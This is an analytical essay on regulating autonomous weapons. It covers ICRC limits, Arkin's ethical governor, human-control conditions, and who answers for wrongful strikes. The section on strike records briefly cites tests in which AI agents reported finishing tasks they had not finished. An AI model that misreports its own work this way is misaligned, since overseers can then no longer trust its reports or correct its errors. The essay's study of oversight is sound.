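Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with a crew inside. A 1997 treaty already draws a similar line for mines, banning anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. The distinction makes sense as a way to reduce mistakes, because a tank remains a military object from one hour to the next. It does less for soldiers who want to surrender, because a weapon that recognises tanks by their shape will not detect that the crew has given up.

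### What each limit prevents

The ICRC proposes combining several limits on the weapons that remain legal, because each addresses a different way an attack can go wrong.

Limiting target types reduces the chance that the weapon will mistake a civilian object for a military one. The ICRC would allow the weapon to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, warships and tanks. This excludes objects that are lawful targets only in particular circumstances, such as a hotel housing troops or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Objects that are military by nature are also usually easier to distinguish from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature of a submarine, but utility trucks that soldiers have taken over look just like the trucks families are escaping in.

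Restricting the area keeps the weapon away from places that nobody has checked. The ICRC also wants users to choose places without civilians, such as stretches of sea far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds. Choosing such places prevents harm that better target recognition cannot, because a weapon may correctly identify a tank and still kill the people standing next to it.

Limits on how long a weapon may stay active address the risk that the commander's information will go out of date. A road may be empty when she studies it and full of refugees three hours later. The longer the weapon stays active, the less she can predict from her original assessment what it will find.

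A cap on the number of attacks limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake. It also limits how many attacks the weapon can make after the military reason for them has weakened. Destroying one more radar may be very valuable at the start of an air raid but have little value once the aircraft have left, so a risk to civilians that was proportionate for the early strikes may be excessive for the later ones.

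The ability to abort lets people respond to dangers they discover after launch, but it works only if someone is paying attention, which is difficult when almost nothing happens. Boulanin and colleagues quote a commander of Patriot air-defence missiles who described "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They also cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for operating robots safely, which requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. A single drone with one payload would need three people. A swarm of 50 such drones would need 101, which an army that bought the swarm to save on personnel is unlikely to provide.

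If the users cannot reach the weapon, it has to disable or destroy itself. A 1907 treaty already required contact mines at sea to become harmless when whoever laid them lost control of them. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars similarly call for human intervention or a fail-safe. Self-deactivation prevents a lost weapon from killing people after its mission, but it does not prevent a wrongful attack during the mission.

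All these limits depend on the weapon keeping the settings people gave it. If it could extend its search area or learn a new target profile after launch, it would be carrying out a mission the commander had not approved. The ICRC addresses this in its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, citing machine learning that alters what triggers an attack as an example. Engineers can write some of the limits into the weapon's software, although that raises other problems.

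### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows how much area and time can affect the number of wrongful attacks. Suppose a munition searches farmland for armoured vehicles. It encounters civilian vehicles that it could mistake for targets at a rate of 0.4 per square kilometre per hour, and each encounter has a 2% chance of ending in a wrongful attack. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the area in square kilometres × the time in hours × 0.4 × 0.02.

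| | Loose limits | Tight limits |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 25 square km | 4 square km |
| Time | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Civilian vehicles met, on average | 20 | 0.8 |
| Wrongful attacks expected | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| Chance of at least one | 33% | 1.6% |
| Wrongful attacks expected over 1,000 missions | 400 | 16 |

If wrongful attacks occur independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. If λ is 0.4, the chance is 33%.

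Tighter limits cut the expected harm per mission by a factor of 25, but they also cut the area the weapon searches by the same factor. An army that flew 25 short missions in place of each long one would be back to 0.4 wrongful attacks. So the limits reduce the total only if the army searches less, or if its officers check again before each launch and avoid civilians. If these checks reduced the number of civilian vehicles the weapon encountered by three quarters, the 25 short missions would produce a total of 0.1 wrongful attacks.

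The calculation assumes that civilian traffic is equally heavy everywhere and at all times, that every encounter carries the same risk, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. It also assumes that nobody aborts the mission or caps the number of attacks. Real traffic gathers on roads and in convoys, and an enemy who disguises his tanks as lorries could push the error rate well above 2%.

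When errors repeat across a fleet, the average can hide a small chance of a very large number of wrongful attacks. Suppose every munition runs the same software, which has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes all of them attack every civilian vehicle they could mistake for a target. Without the fault, they make no errors. Over 1,000 tight missions, the average is still 16 wrongful attacks, but there is a 98% chance of none and a 2% chance of about 800. Testing could easily miss the fault if it appeared only in untested conditions.

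Limits help here in a way that the averages do not show. A cap of one attack per mission would reduce the 800 to about 550, even if no munition used up its attack on a real target. Short missions would help more if the army staggered the launches, because officers who heard about the first few attacks could ground the rest of the fleet. Under the original assumptions, 16 wrongful attacks remain even if everybody obeys the tight limits, and the limits do not settle who should answer for them.

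### Why the rules should be fixed

Some states think national measures are enough. They argue that commanders can apply existing law to each attack, and that a weapon that would be unlawful in a town may be lawful in a desert. Supporters of limits agree that lawfulness can depend on where a weapon is used, but they don't want to leave the decision to the commander alone.

One argument for fixed limits is that the person who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge a range of possible strikes rather than a particular one. Limits narrow that range enough for her to judge it properly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not want the limits to replace her judgement, and she would still have to call off a mission that met every limit but was likely to kill too many civilians.

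The invented example suggests another reason. An officer who badly wants to destroy the target will probably accept a 1.6% risk of a wrongful attack. So will the next officer, and both decisions may be reasonable. Nobody who looks at one mission at a time will see the 16 wrongful attacks, but the people who write the rules can, and they can decide whether 16 is too many.

States also disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC thinks many of the limits it proposes should already follow from a rigorous legal review of a new weapon, but it doubts that separate national reviews will produce the same limits. With a treaty, designers and officers in every member state would know what the law requires of them.

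The history of landmines is the ICRC's main precedent. In 1980 states agreed on restrictions, which soon proved too weak. In 1996 they added requirements for fencing and monitoring, and limits on how long mines could remain active. A year later most states decided this was still not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them completely. The episode is good evidence for simple bans but less encouraging about the second tier of the ICRC's scheme, because limits on time and place, with a duty to keep civilians away, are much like the restrictions that states found inadequate in the 1990s.

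The ICRC also wants the rules adopted soon. It considers bans most successful when they come before armies have the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995, because no army has to give it up. Autonomous weapons are no longer clearly at that stage. In 2021 the ICRC knew of none in use against people, apart from mines, but by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was reporting that autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield in Ukraine.

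### When a limit would cost lives

Any fixed rule will sometimes forbid the better action. Suppose enemy soldiers are using ordinary trucks to move rockets through a village, and the radio links are down. A small autonomous munition might destroy the trucks and harm nobody else, while an artillery barrage would kill several villagers. A rule that allows autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature would forbid using the munition, even though commanders already have a duty of precaution to choose the means that will do least harm to civilians.

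The ICRC replies that limits on autonomy leave most precise weapons available. An army can still use a guided missile if a person has chosen the truck, even if the missile steers itself for the last part of its flight. The ICRC also argues that the proper comparison is between people who choose a specific target and people who use a weapon that will choose for them, rather than between humans and machines. This is a fair correction, but the ICRC also claims that autonomy always makes the effects of an attack harder to anticipate and limit. That may be true in general, but it doesn't show that the munition would do more harm than the artillery.

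The rule also doesn't require anyone to fire the artillery. If the barrage would cause excessive civilian harm, it is unlawful whether or not the munition is available, and the commander has to find another way to stop the trucks or let them go. Letting them go can also lead to deaths if the rockets then hit a town.

It is harder to explain why the rule should not have an exception for cases like this one. Supporters can answer that officers would often be wrong about which cases qualify. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officers use the exception 100 times, saving one civilian each time they are right and killing two each time they are wrong. If they are right 60 times, they save 60 civilians and kill 80. If they are right 90 times, they save 90 and kill 20, so a rule without exceptions would have led to 70 more deaths. The exception does more good than harm once officers are right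 more than about two thirds of the time.

Officers who want to destroy a target have a motive to believe the strike won't harm civilians, which is a reason to expect the lower figure. But the ICRC offers no measurements, and the answer could change as weapons improve. The argument for refusing exceptions is strongest where the facts are hardest to check from a distance, as with people and civilian vehicles.

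The case for limiting what the machine may decide is much weaker for defence against missiles. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. Read literally, this rule could stop a town from using an automatic gun to shoot down incoming rockets, although the gun protects civilians and no human could react fast enough to replace it. The ICRC's 2021 paper mentions air exclusion zones as a way to keep civilians out of the area, so perhaps clearing the sky of civilian aircraft would be enough. But debris would still fall on the people below, and a treaty meant to allow such guns would have to say so.

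## Limits written into the weapon's own software

A treaty can limit what an autonomous weapon may attack, but it relies on the people who launch the weapon to obey it. Engineers could enforce some limits in the weapon itself, with software that stops it from firing outside its assigned area or close to a hospital. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, set out the best-known design of this kind in a 2007 technical report and then in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He hypothesized that robots could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers do.

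Arkin's design uses both strategies that governments are weighing. Its ethical governor blocks attacks that break rules fixed in advance, and its responsibility advisor requires a named person to accept responsibility before the mission starts.

### The ethical governor

The governor takes its name from the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running at a safe speed. It sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the robot's weapons, so every proposed attack must pass through it. It can block an attack, or change which weapon the robot uses and where the robot releases it, but it cannot start an attack.

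It uses two lists of rules, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come mainly from IHL and forbid acts such as attacking a hospital. The obligations come from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom a force is to use its weapons. Each rule has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical formula for the software. For example, the formula for cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

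When the robot proposes an attack, the governor goes through five steps:

1. It turns sensor data and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is in the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It compares the recognition software's confidence in the target with a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It checks every prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one to the operator.
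4. It checks the obligations. If none applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians, looks for a way of attacking that reduces it, and blocks the attack if too much harm remains.

Arkin's formal requirement is that ρ ∉ P_unethical for every action ρ that the robot carries out, where P_unethical is the set of all unethical lethal actions. If the robot proposes an action in that set, the governor replaces it with no attack at all. This states the aim without saying how to achieve it. In symbols, the test that the governor applies comes to roughly this:

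λ ≥ τ, and ∀c ∈ F: ¬c(ρ), and ∃c ∈ O: c(ρ), and h(ρ) ≤ H(m)

Here λ is the recognition software's confidence in the target, τ is the threshold, F is the set of prohibitions, and O is the set of obligations. h(ρ) is the expected civilian harm from the attack, and H(m) is the most harm the rules allow for a target of military importance m. The weapon may fire only if the software has identified the target confidently enough, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected civilian harm is within the limit for a target of that importance.

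The law permits many attacks without requiring them, so the obligations make the governor stricter than the law. They also limit the weapon to carrying out its orders. In a chapter for the United Nations' disarmament office, Arkin compares the robot to a soldier, who gets a mission from someone else and may kill only in support of it.

If an officer forgets to enter an obligation, the weapon holds its fire. But if an engineer forgets a prohibition, or a hospital is missing from the map, the governor can allow an attack that it should block.

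### A convoy near a hospital

Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulation. In one scenario, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside its permitted zone. A hospital is to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a parked taxi to the south. The researchers had set the drone to attack any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to restrain.

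No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and one of the obligations is to attack enemy convoys, so the governor next checks for civilian harm. It starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb, and searches for a place to release it. It rejects positions where the blast would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, or the apartment building, which the convoy is not important enough to justify. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, although people in the taxi may die. The rules permit a low level of civilian harm for this target, so the governor allows the attack.

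The order of the search matters because the governor stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result. In the simulation, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying the convoy and each missile only 20%. But the bomb could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, and a missile only those within 20 feet. If the missiles' chances are independent, firing all four would succeed 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time and might well spare the taxi. The governor never evaluates this option, though a human commander's duty of precaution would require her to consider it.

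These figures were placeholders, and a programmer could easily change the search. But she would then have to decide how large a drop in the chance of success to accept to protect the people in the taxi. In this design, whoever writes the code makes that legal and moral judgement.

### The responsibility advisor

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan present the responsibility advisor partly as a reply to Sparrow. They agree with him that someone has to be responsible for a war crime, but think this is possible if people openly accept responsibility at every stage. They admit it would be naive to expect the advisor to settle every case.

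Before a mission, the operator enters her name, her military identification number and the date of her last training, and the software checks that she is authorised. She picks a mission that a commander has approved. The screen shows her the mission's obligations one at a time, and she has to accept each one. The explanations must cover why force is necessary, how the robot determines who is a target, and how it will keep its response proportionate. She also sees news reports of similar cases and any prohibitions that have changed since her training. Finally, she types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

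The advisor also deals with attempts to overrule the governor:

| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override, by two people | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | None | The weapon fires |
| Fire | Override, by one person | The weapon cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately, but it takes two, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, to override the governor when it has blocked one. The operator sees each rule the attack would break, with an explanation, and ticks them off one by one. The software then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities, which few armies would be likely to accept. Arkin and colleagues hold that after an override the robot is no longer autonomous but an extension of the soldier, and that the people who overrode the governor must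 accept full responsibility.

The design combines the governor's and the operator's decisions with an exclusive-or function, which is a flaw because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. If the governor withdraws its permission just before the operator presses the button to stop an attack, her override would release the weapon. The two-person rule should prevent this, but separate controls for stopping an attack and forcing one would be safer.

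It is also doubtful whether anyone should be able to force an attack. Arkin and colleagues allow for it because Michael Walzer thought that leaders might have to break the laws of war in the face of an imminent catastrophe. But they generally advise against using this option and say it may be wise to leave it out of the design. That seems right, because a commander facing a catastrophe has other weapons and doesn't need this one to be able to break the law.

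### When one part fails

Suppose the drone mistakes a line of school buses for a military convoy. The governor allows the attack even though all the rules are correct, because it checks only the statements it receives from the recognition software. The advisor leaves a record of who accepted which rules and whether anyone overrode the governor. If the weapon also stored the statements the governor received, investigators could see whether the fault lay in the recognition software, the rules or the map.

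This would help trace an error through a large organisation, since the operator's typed name identifies someone who owes an explanation. It would not make her blameworthy, because she accepted a rule about convoys and saw no warning on the screen that school buses could be mistaken for one.

Suppose the recognition software works, but the operator clicks through every screen without reading it. The governor still blocks an attack on a hospital. The great advantage of putting a limit in software is that it can protect civilians even when the person in charge is careless. But the operator was also supposed to catch mistakes in the rules by reading the screens. If someone has swapped two digits in the coordinates of the permitted zone, she will sign off on the error and the governor will enforce the wrong zone.

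Each part offers some protection when the other fails, but both depend on the same rules. An override removes the governor's protection, and the only safeguard left is the prospect that two people will have to explain themselves afterwards.

### Recognising the target

Arkin's group described accurate target recognition as a major assumption of their research. They gave reasons to think it would eventually be possible, but the governor does not provide it.

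A confidence threshold helps less if conditions in battle differ from those in testing. Suppose the software correctly recognises 95% of military lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 99% of the lorries it flags as military are military. On a road with 10 military lorries and 1,000 civilian ones, it will flag on average 9.5 military lorries and 10 civilian ones, so only 49% of those it flags are military. If the software still gives each one the 99% confidence calculated from the test, all of them will pass a 95% threshold. Outside intelligence might correct the confidence figure, if the weapon has a working link and the intelligence is good.

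Recognition also weakens Arkin and colleagues' reply to Matthias. They keep the kind of learning that worried him out of the ethical parts of their design, where people can inspect every rule. Any changes to the rules happen between missions, and the advisor explains them to the operator. This answers Matthias about the rules, but the recognition software lies outside those parts, and a modern version would very probably be a neural network. If it mistakes a bus for a lorry, the rules will allow the attack, even though people can read them.

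### How much of the law fits in code

Arkin told Robohub that the logic doesn't have to be deep, because in many cases the rules are so explicit. Some rules are that explicit. Engineers can write a permitted zone or a list of hospitals into software, along with most of the limits the ICRC wants on area, time and target type.

Even explicit rules can change when they are turned into code. Another of the simulations re-creates a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor blocks the attack because the fighters are in a cemetery, which it treats as cultural property. The law does not protect every cemetery in this way, and cultural property can lose its protection if fighters use it for military purposes. The rule also doesn't cover civilian mourners, so if the funeral were in an open field, only the estimate of civilian harm could stop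 the attack.

A rule stricter than the law may be acceptable, and supporters of limits want several such rules. But the governor then applies somebody's simplified version of IHL, which may be stricter than the law in some places and weaker in others, so it is misleading to describe the governor as applying IHL.

Proportionality is much harder to code, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The prototype used a table that rated each target's importance from 1 to 5 and sorted civilian harm into none, low, medium and high. A target of importance 1 justified no harm, 2 justified low harm, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 high. Since "high" was the top category, no amount of expected harm could stop an attack on a target of importance 5.

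Arkin's group called these values purely hypothetical, and a real army could add a ceiling. It would still have to decide how many civilian deaths each target was worth, and keep those numbers up to date. If the table were filled in before the mission, a radar would keep its old value even after the aircraft it threatened had left.

Lawyers and commanders making these judgements in advance, in a quiet office, may set better limits than a frightened officer under fire, and others can check their work. But they can't foresee every situation, so it is safer for the software to set a low ceiling, blocking any attack likely to harm more than a very few civilians. A person would still have to judge whether the remaining attacks were proportionate. The ceiling would be one more fixed limit, and it wouldn't require the machine to apply the whole legal test.

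### A smaller design

Jason Scholz, an Australian defence scientist, and Jai Galliott proposed a much more limited system, which they call minimally just AI. It would block attacks on plainly protected people and places, such as a hospital marked with a red cross, and on people showing basic signs of surrender. It would not work out whether an attack was required or how many civilian deaths were acceptable. Engineers could add it to a guided missile that a person aims, as well as to an autonomous weapon.

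This design is attractive because its mistakes do less harm. Since it can only block attacks, failing to recognise a hospital leaves the patients no worse off than without it, provided that crews don't trust it so much that they become less careful. Arkin's governor also only blocks attacks, but he meant it to make a weapon fit to choose its own targets, so its mistakes can kill people whom an army would not otherwise have put at risk.

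The drawback is that the software will sometimes block a lawful attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 attacks in 1,000 would hit a marked hospital or ambulance. If the software blocks 80% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it prevents 4 unlawful attacks and about 10 lawful ones. Many armies could accept that, though less readily if a blocked shot left their own soldiers exposed.

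It would also leave most civilians unprotected, because they don't carry a protective sign. A family's truck has no red cross on its roof, and neither did the civilian port where the radar-seeking munition killed two technicians. That munition could not have detected a red cross anyway, but it could have checked its position against a list of protected sites.

Enemies could exploit the software by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry or copying an electronic beacon that marks people who want to surrender. IHL forbids this deception, and a hospital can lose its protection, normally after a warning, if fighters use it to harm their enemy. A person might notice soldiers loading shells into the lorry, but software that checks only for the red cross would protect it.

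Letting officers override the software would solve this problem, but it would also let them attack a real ambulance that they wrongly suspected. Without an override, the enemy can safely move ammunition past any weapon that runs the software. Having no override seems less bad, at least for weapons that choose their own targets, because the army can still look more closely and use a different weapon. Arkin's governor has the same problem, since an enemy who learns its prohibitions will know where to put vehicles so that the weapon won't attack them.

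### Who answers for the rules

There is little evidence about how well either design would work. Arkin's project began with a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office. The grant paid for a survey of opinion, a design and a proof of concept. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

To test the advisor, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and tried to set up two missions: the Taliban funeral, and one from a video in which a US helicopter crew wounds a man and is then told to kill him. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. Arkin and colleagues left it to later experiments to test whether people obey the law more closely when they use the advisor. No results from 2025 or 2026 appear to be public for either Arkin's design or the smaller one on a real weapon.

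Even a well-tested governor would need people to answer for its rules. Arkin and colleagues place great responsibility on whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code. They also say a developer must accept responsibility for each rule before it goes into a weapon in service. In the prototype, however, only the operator types a name on the final screen.

Deciding what each person should answer for is harder than adding more names. A lawyer might approve a rule that forbids attacks near schools, and an engineer might reasonably take "near" to mean within 200 metres. If the weapon then kills children 250 metres from their school, both can say they did their jobs.

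## The case for keeping a human answerable

Supporters of accountability would have assigned someone, before launch, to check that the engineer's 200 metres served the purpose of the lawyer's rule about schools. That person would now have to explain why the distance had seemed enough, and could lose her post if she had no good answer.

On this view, any use of force should above all be traceable to a person who could have decided otherwise and who must explain the result. Whether she or a machine picked the target matters less. Someone who knows she must answer for a strike has a reason to set careful limits for that mission, including some that no treaty would contain. She can also act where a fixed rule would give the wrong result, for example by sending the small munition against the rocket trucks in the village and defending her choice afterwards.

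To be answerable for an autonomous weapon's use, a person must have been able to decide otherwise, not just have her name on a form. She needs a real alternative, the authority to take it, and enough information to see why she should.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and diplomats argued for years about meaningful human control without agreeing on what it requires. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) restates both for software that does office work, but the conditions apply equally well to weapons.

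Tracking means that what a system does varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the reasons had been different, the system would have behaved differently. Let R stand for "there is good reason to attack this object" and A for "the attack goes ahead". Tracking then requires roughly this:

R □→ A, and ¬R □→ ¬A

Here X □→ Y means that if X were true, Y would be true. The second half protects civilians because it requires that the attack would not happen if there were no good reason for it.

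Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. That person must also understand that the responsibility is theirs.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, so a weapon that strikes without approval can largely meet both. A strike can also fail both conditions even though a person approved it.

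### The same munition with and without approval

Suppose the munition that killed two technicians at a civilian port had needed an operator's approval to strike. It finds the port's radar and sends her a dot on a map, the label "hostile radar" and a button. She has ten seconds to respond. The map doesn't show the port, and nobody has told her that some harbour radars resemble hostile ones. She presses the button, as she would have if the radar had been military. Tracking fails because the attack does not depend on whether the radar is civilian or military, which matters most. Tracing fails too if the officers who bought the system and wrote the procedure understood it no better than she does.

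Suppose another army uses the same munition without an approval step. A captain who has trained with it knows about the harbour radars, so she checks a register of civilian transmitters and picks a stretch of coast that has none. She sets the munition to shut down after 20 minutes, when the last of her side's aircraft should have passed. The munition finds and destroys an air-defence radar.

| What if this had been different? | Operator with a button | Captain without one |
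|---|---|---|
| The radar is civilian | She approves the strike | She chooses another area or doesn't launch |
| The radar stops transmitting | The munition breaks off | The munition breaks off |
| The aircraft turn back early | The munition still strikes | The munition can strike until its time runs out |
| The radar's crew surrender | The munition still strikes | The munition still strikes |

The captain's strike can be traced to someone who understood the weapon. It also tracks the reasons for attacking better than the operator's strike does, mainly because of what she did before launch. But the munition can't respond to a surrender, and if her register were out of date, she could hit a port as well.

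The captain met the conditions largely by limiting where and when the weapon could operate. A supporter of accountability can therefore care about these limits as much as the ICRC does, but disagree about who should set them. The ICRC wants states to set them by treaty, whereas the captain set her own for one mission.

An army could test for tracking, meaning whether strike decisions respond to morally relevant facts, by running pairs of trials that differ in only one fact. Suppose operators approve 95 of 100 strikes on military radars and 90 of 100 on civilian ones. Whether the target is civilian then changes the outcome only about five times in 100, so the approval step gives civilians little protection.

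Baum and colleagues point out that the original framework does not specify whose reasons a weapon should track. A weapon could perfectly track the reasons of a commander who wanted to terrorise a town. For weapons, IHL partly answers the question by requiring commanders to treat the presence of civilians as a reason for restraint, whatever they want.

Reasons can also be close to an action or far from it. Baum and colleagues borrow Giulio Mecacci's example of a self-driving car that brakes, merges and yields perfectly but ignores its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a munition could recognise every radar correctly and keep destroying them after the aircraft they threatened had landed.

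### Naming someone at each stage

If an army waits until after a bad strike to work out who was responsible, everyone involved has a motive to point at someone else. It can avoid some of this by naming people in advance and telling each of them what she will have to explain. For the radar-hunting munition, the list might look like this:

| Stage | Who answers | What she must be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
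| Design | Chief engineer | Which signals are in the library, and what the munition could confuse them with |
| Legal review and testing | Approving official | What the tests covered and what they left out |
| Mission settings | Planner | Why she chose this area, this duration and this number of attacks |
| Launch | Commander | Why she used this weapon, and what civilian harm she expected |
| Supervision | Operator | What she could see, and when she could have intervened |

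Problems are likely where one person's work passes to the next. Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

- Specification: the person who instructs the system leaves out something important.
- Translation: the system cannot take up her instructions in the form she meant.
- Compliance: the system doesn't follow the instructions while it is running.
- Inspection: nobody properly checks afterwards what the system did.

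They would have the person who gave the instructions answer for poor specification and careless inspection, and the system's provider answer for the other two failures. The rule about schools could involve a failure of specification, because the lawyer left "near" vague, or of translation, because the engineer chose a number without asking her. Baum and colleagues would let both be fully answerable, since they reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided. That seems right for explanations, because each of them can owe a complete one, but compensation does have to be divided.

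A general may have authority over hundreds of munitions but know less about them than the sergeant who maintains them. Naming her as the accountable person meets the tracing requirement only if someone has told her what the sergeant knows and she has understood it.

### Recording enough to reconstruct a strike

The people on the list can explain a strike only if they know what happened. Investigators need the mission settings, the sensor data and a record of what people decided to reconstruct it. For the strike on the port, the settings would include the area, the time limit and the version of the signal library. The record would show who launched the munition, what appeared on her screen and how long she had to decide.

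A small omission from the munition's records can hide the cause of a mistaken strike. Suppose the munition scored the port's radar 0.97 as a hostile radar and 0.96 as a harbour radar. If it stored only the higher score, investigators would see a confident match and might conclude that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. With both scores, they would see that the two were almost equal and could ask the chief engineer why she let the munition strike anyway.

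Baum and colleagues ask for records that people can compare with the instructions they gave. A million accurate entries would not meet this requirement if no human could read them all. People also need to review many missions together, because a pattern of errors near ports may not show up in any single strike. They then have to apply what they learn to the other weapons before the next launch.

Reliable records are harder to keep for weapons than for office software. A munition destroys its memory when it hits something, so it has to transmit its data first. If the enemy is jamming its link, the data may never arrive. People may also have the least chance to correct a mistake in strikes made under jamming, so the worst errors could have the poorest records. An army could reduce the problem by storing the settings and the launch decision outside the munition. It should also keep raw data,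 not just the system's own report. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

Somebody outside the army has to be able to ask for the records. Baum and colleagues describe answerability as a power that certain people hold to demand reasons. The technicians' families are obvious candidates to hold it, but they are probably citizens of the enemy state, and the army will want to keep its signal library secret. An independent inspector with access to secret material could ask the families' questions for them, although they would have to trust her.

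### Accepting responsibility in advance

Arkin's responsibility advisor requires an operator to type her name before a mission. Champagne and Tonkens would place responsibility higher in the hierarchy. Under their "blank check", someone of high military or civilian standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does, even if nothing except this agreement connects her to a particular death. They see this as a burden of high office, accepted in return for its prestige. The idea has some precedent in politics, where ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by officials they have never met. Asking for a signature also tests confidence in the weapon, and if nobody senior will sign, the army ought to find out why.

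Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard object that responsibility based only on holding an office is nominal and may create scapegoats. In 2022 they proposed a "moral gambit". The people who design, develop and deploy a weapon know that it may do things they cannot predict. If they go ahead, they hope that nothing goes wrong and accept moral responsibility, as individuals, for whatever happens. Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023) treats the gambit as similar to the blank check, but the responsibility is more personal, and nobody can order people to accept it.

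Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to give these people systems they can interpret, assessments of how predictable each system is, and good technical training. Armies would have to justify each use by weighing its risks and benefits, and they would need audits and a way to put mistakes right.

Taddeo and Blanchard refuse to extend the gambit to lethal autonomous weapons, because the person accepting it would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack. Soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but Taddeo and Blanchard think they did so on the understanding that the enemy would kill them intentionally, not as the result of a failed gamble.

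This refusal does not cover every weapon that might kill, because Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by purpose. On their definition, a system meant to destroy equipment is non-lethal even if it might kill someone, whereas the CCW experts' definition of a lethal autonomous weapon includes systems meant only to destroy equipment. Taddeo and Blanchard would permit the gambit for such a system only if its users had reduced the risk of killing someone as far as possible. They might therefore allow a munition that attacks unstaffed radars but not one that targets soldiers. Their position is close to the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, and they reach it by asking what a person can decently accept responsibility for.

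Taddeo and Blanchard's reason for the refusal may also rule out attacks that the law allows. An officer who fires artillery at soldiers near a village also risks other people's lives, and the law lets her do so if the expected harm is not excessive. They can reply that she at least knows what she is aiming at. That reply is weaker when the weapon's choice of target is more predictable, and the captain's munition is fairly predictable on its empty stretch of coast.

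### Agreeing to be blamed

Suppose two captains launch identical munitions in identical conditions. Both take every reasonable precaution, and each munition kills a family. The only difference is that the first captain signed a form accepting responsibility for whatever happened. It would be odd to think she behaved worse. Blame depends on what people do and why they do it, and both captains did the same thing for the same reasons.

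The signature does change what others may fairly ask of the first captain. She is like someone who guarantees a friend's loan. If the friend doesn't pay, the guarantor has to, but she isn't the one who defaulted. Signing may make the captain liable to lose her command or suffer another penalty she agreed to, but it doesn't make her blameworthy.

Signing can still affect blame indirectly. If the form committed the officer to checking the register of transmitters and she didn't, she broke a promise. If she signed for the use of a badly tested weapon over a crowded town, she is to blame for taking that risk. In both cases the blame comes from her own conduct. Taddeo and Blanchard want her to accept blame as a judgement on her moral character, and a conscientious officer might well feel that way, but people can feel guilty about things that were not their fault.

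Baum and colleagues give a more accurate account of what the captain owes, drawing on Maximilian Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability. As in law, "strict" means that the duty to answer applies whether or not anyone was at fault. The captain has to give her reasons. She might justify the launch by showing that it was not wrong, or admit that something was wrong but show that blaming her would be unfair. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

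The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm she had no chance to foresee, because she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that she could respond to those reasons earlier, by taking precautions against that type of harm. This reply fits the captain well, since she chose the area and the time limit. It fits much less well if an officer receives a munition an hour before the attack with its settings already locked, in which case whoever locked them has more to answer for.

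The first captain would be answerable in this sense even without her signature. The second captain owes the same explanation because she also had the chance to take precautions. Accepting responsibility in advance mainly makes the duty clear to everyone and makes it fairer to attach penalties to it. This would give a bereaved family much of what Sparrow says it is owed, but it would not give him a proper target for punishment. Whether a court could go further depends on the law.

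### Whether an army would enforce it

An army can name people, keep records and collect signatures, and still do nothing after a bad strike. Chomanski thinks this is likely. He imagines an officer called Jay, who accepted the moral gambit and lost. If Jay is morally responsible for serious damage, he should face some adverse consequence, though not necessarily a legal one, unless there is an excellent reason why he shouldn't. Chomanski doubts that Jay would face any.

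His main example is a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, along with seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon first said the strike was necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, then admitted in September that it was a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law. Two senior generals recommended punishing nobody, and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed.

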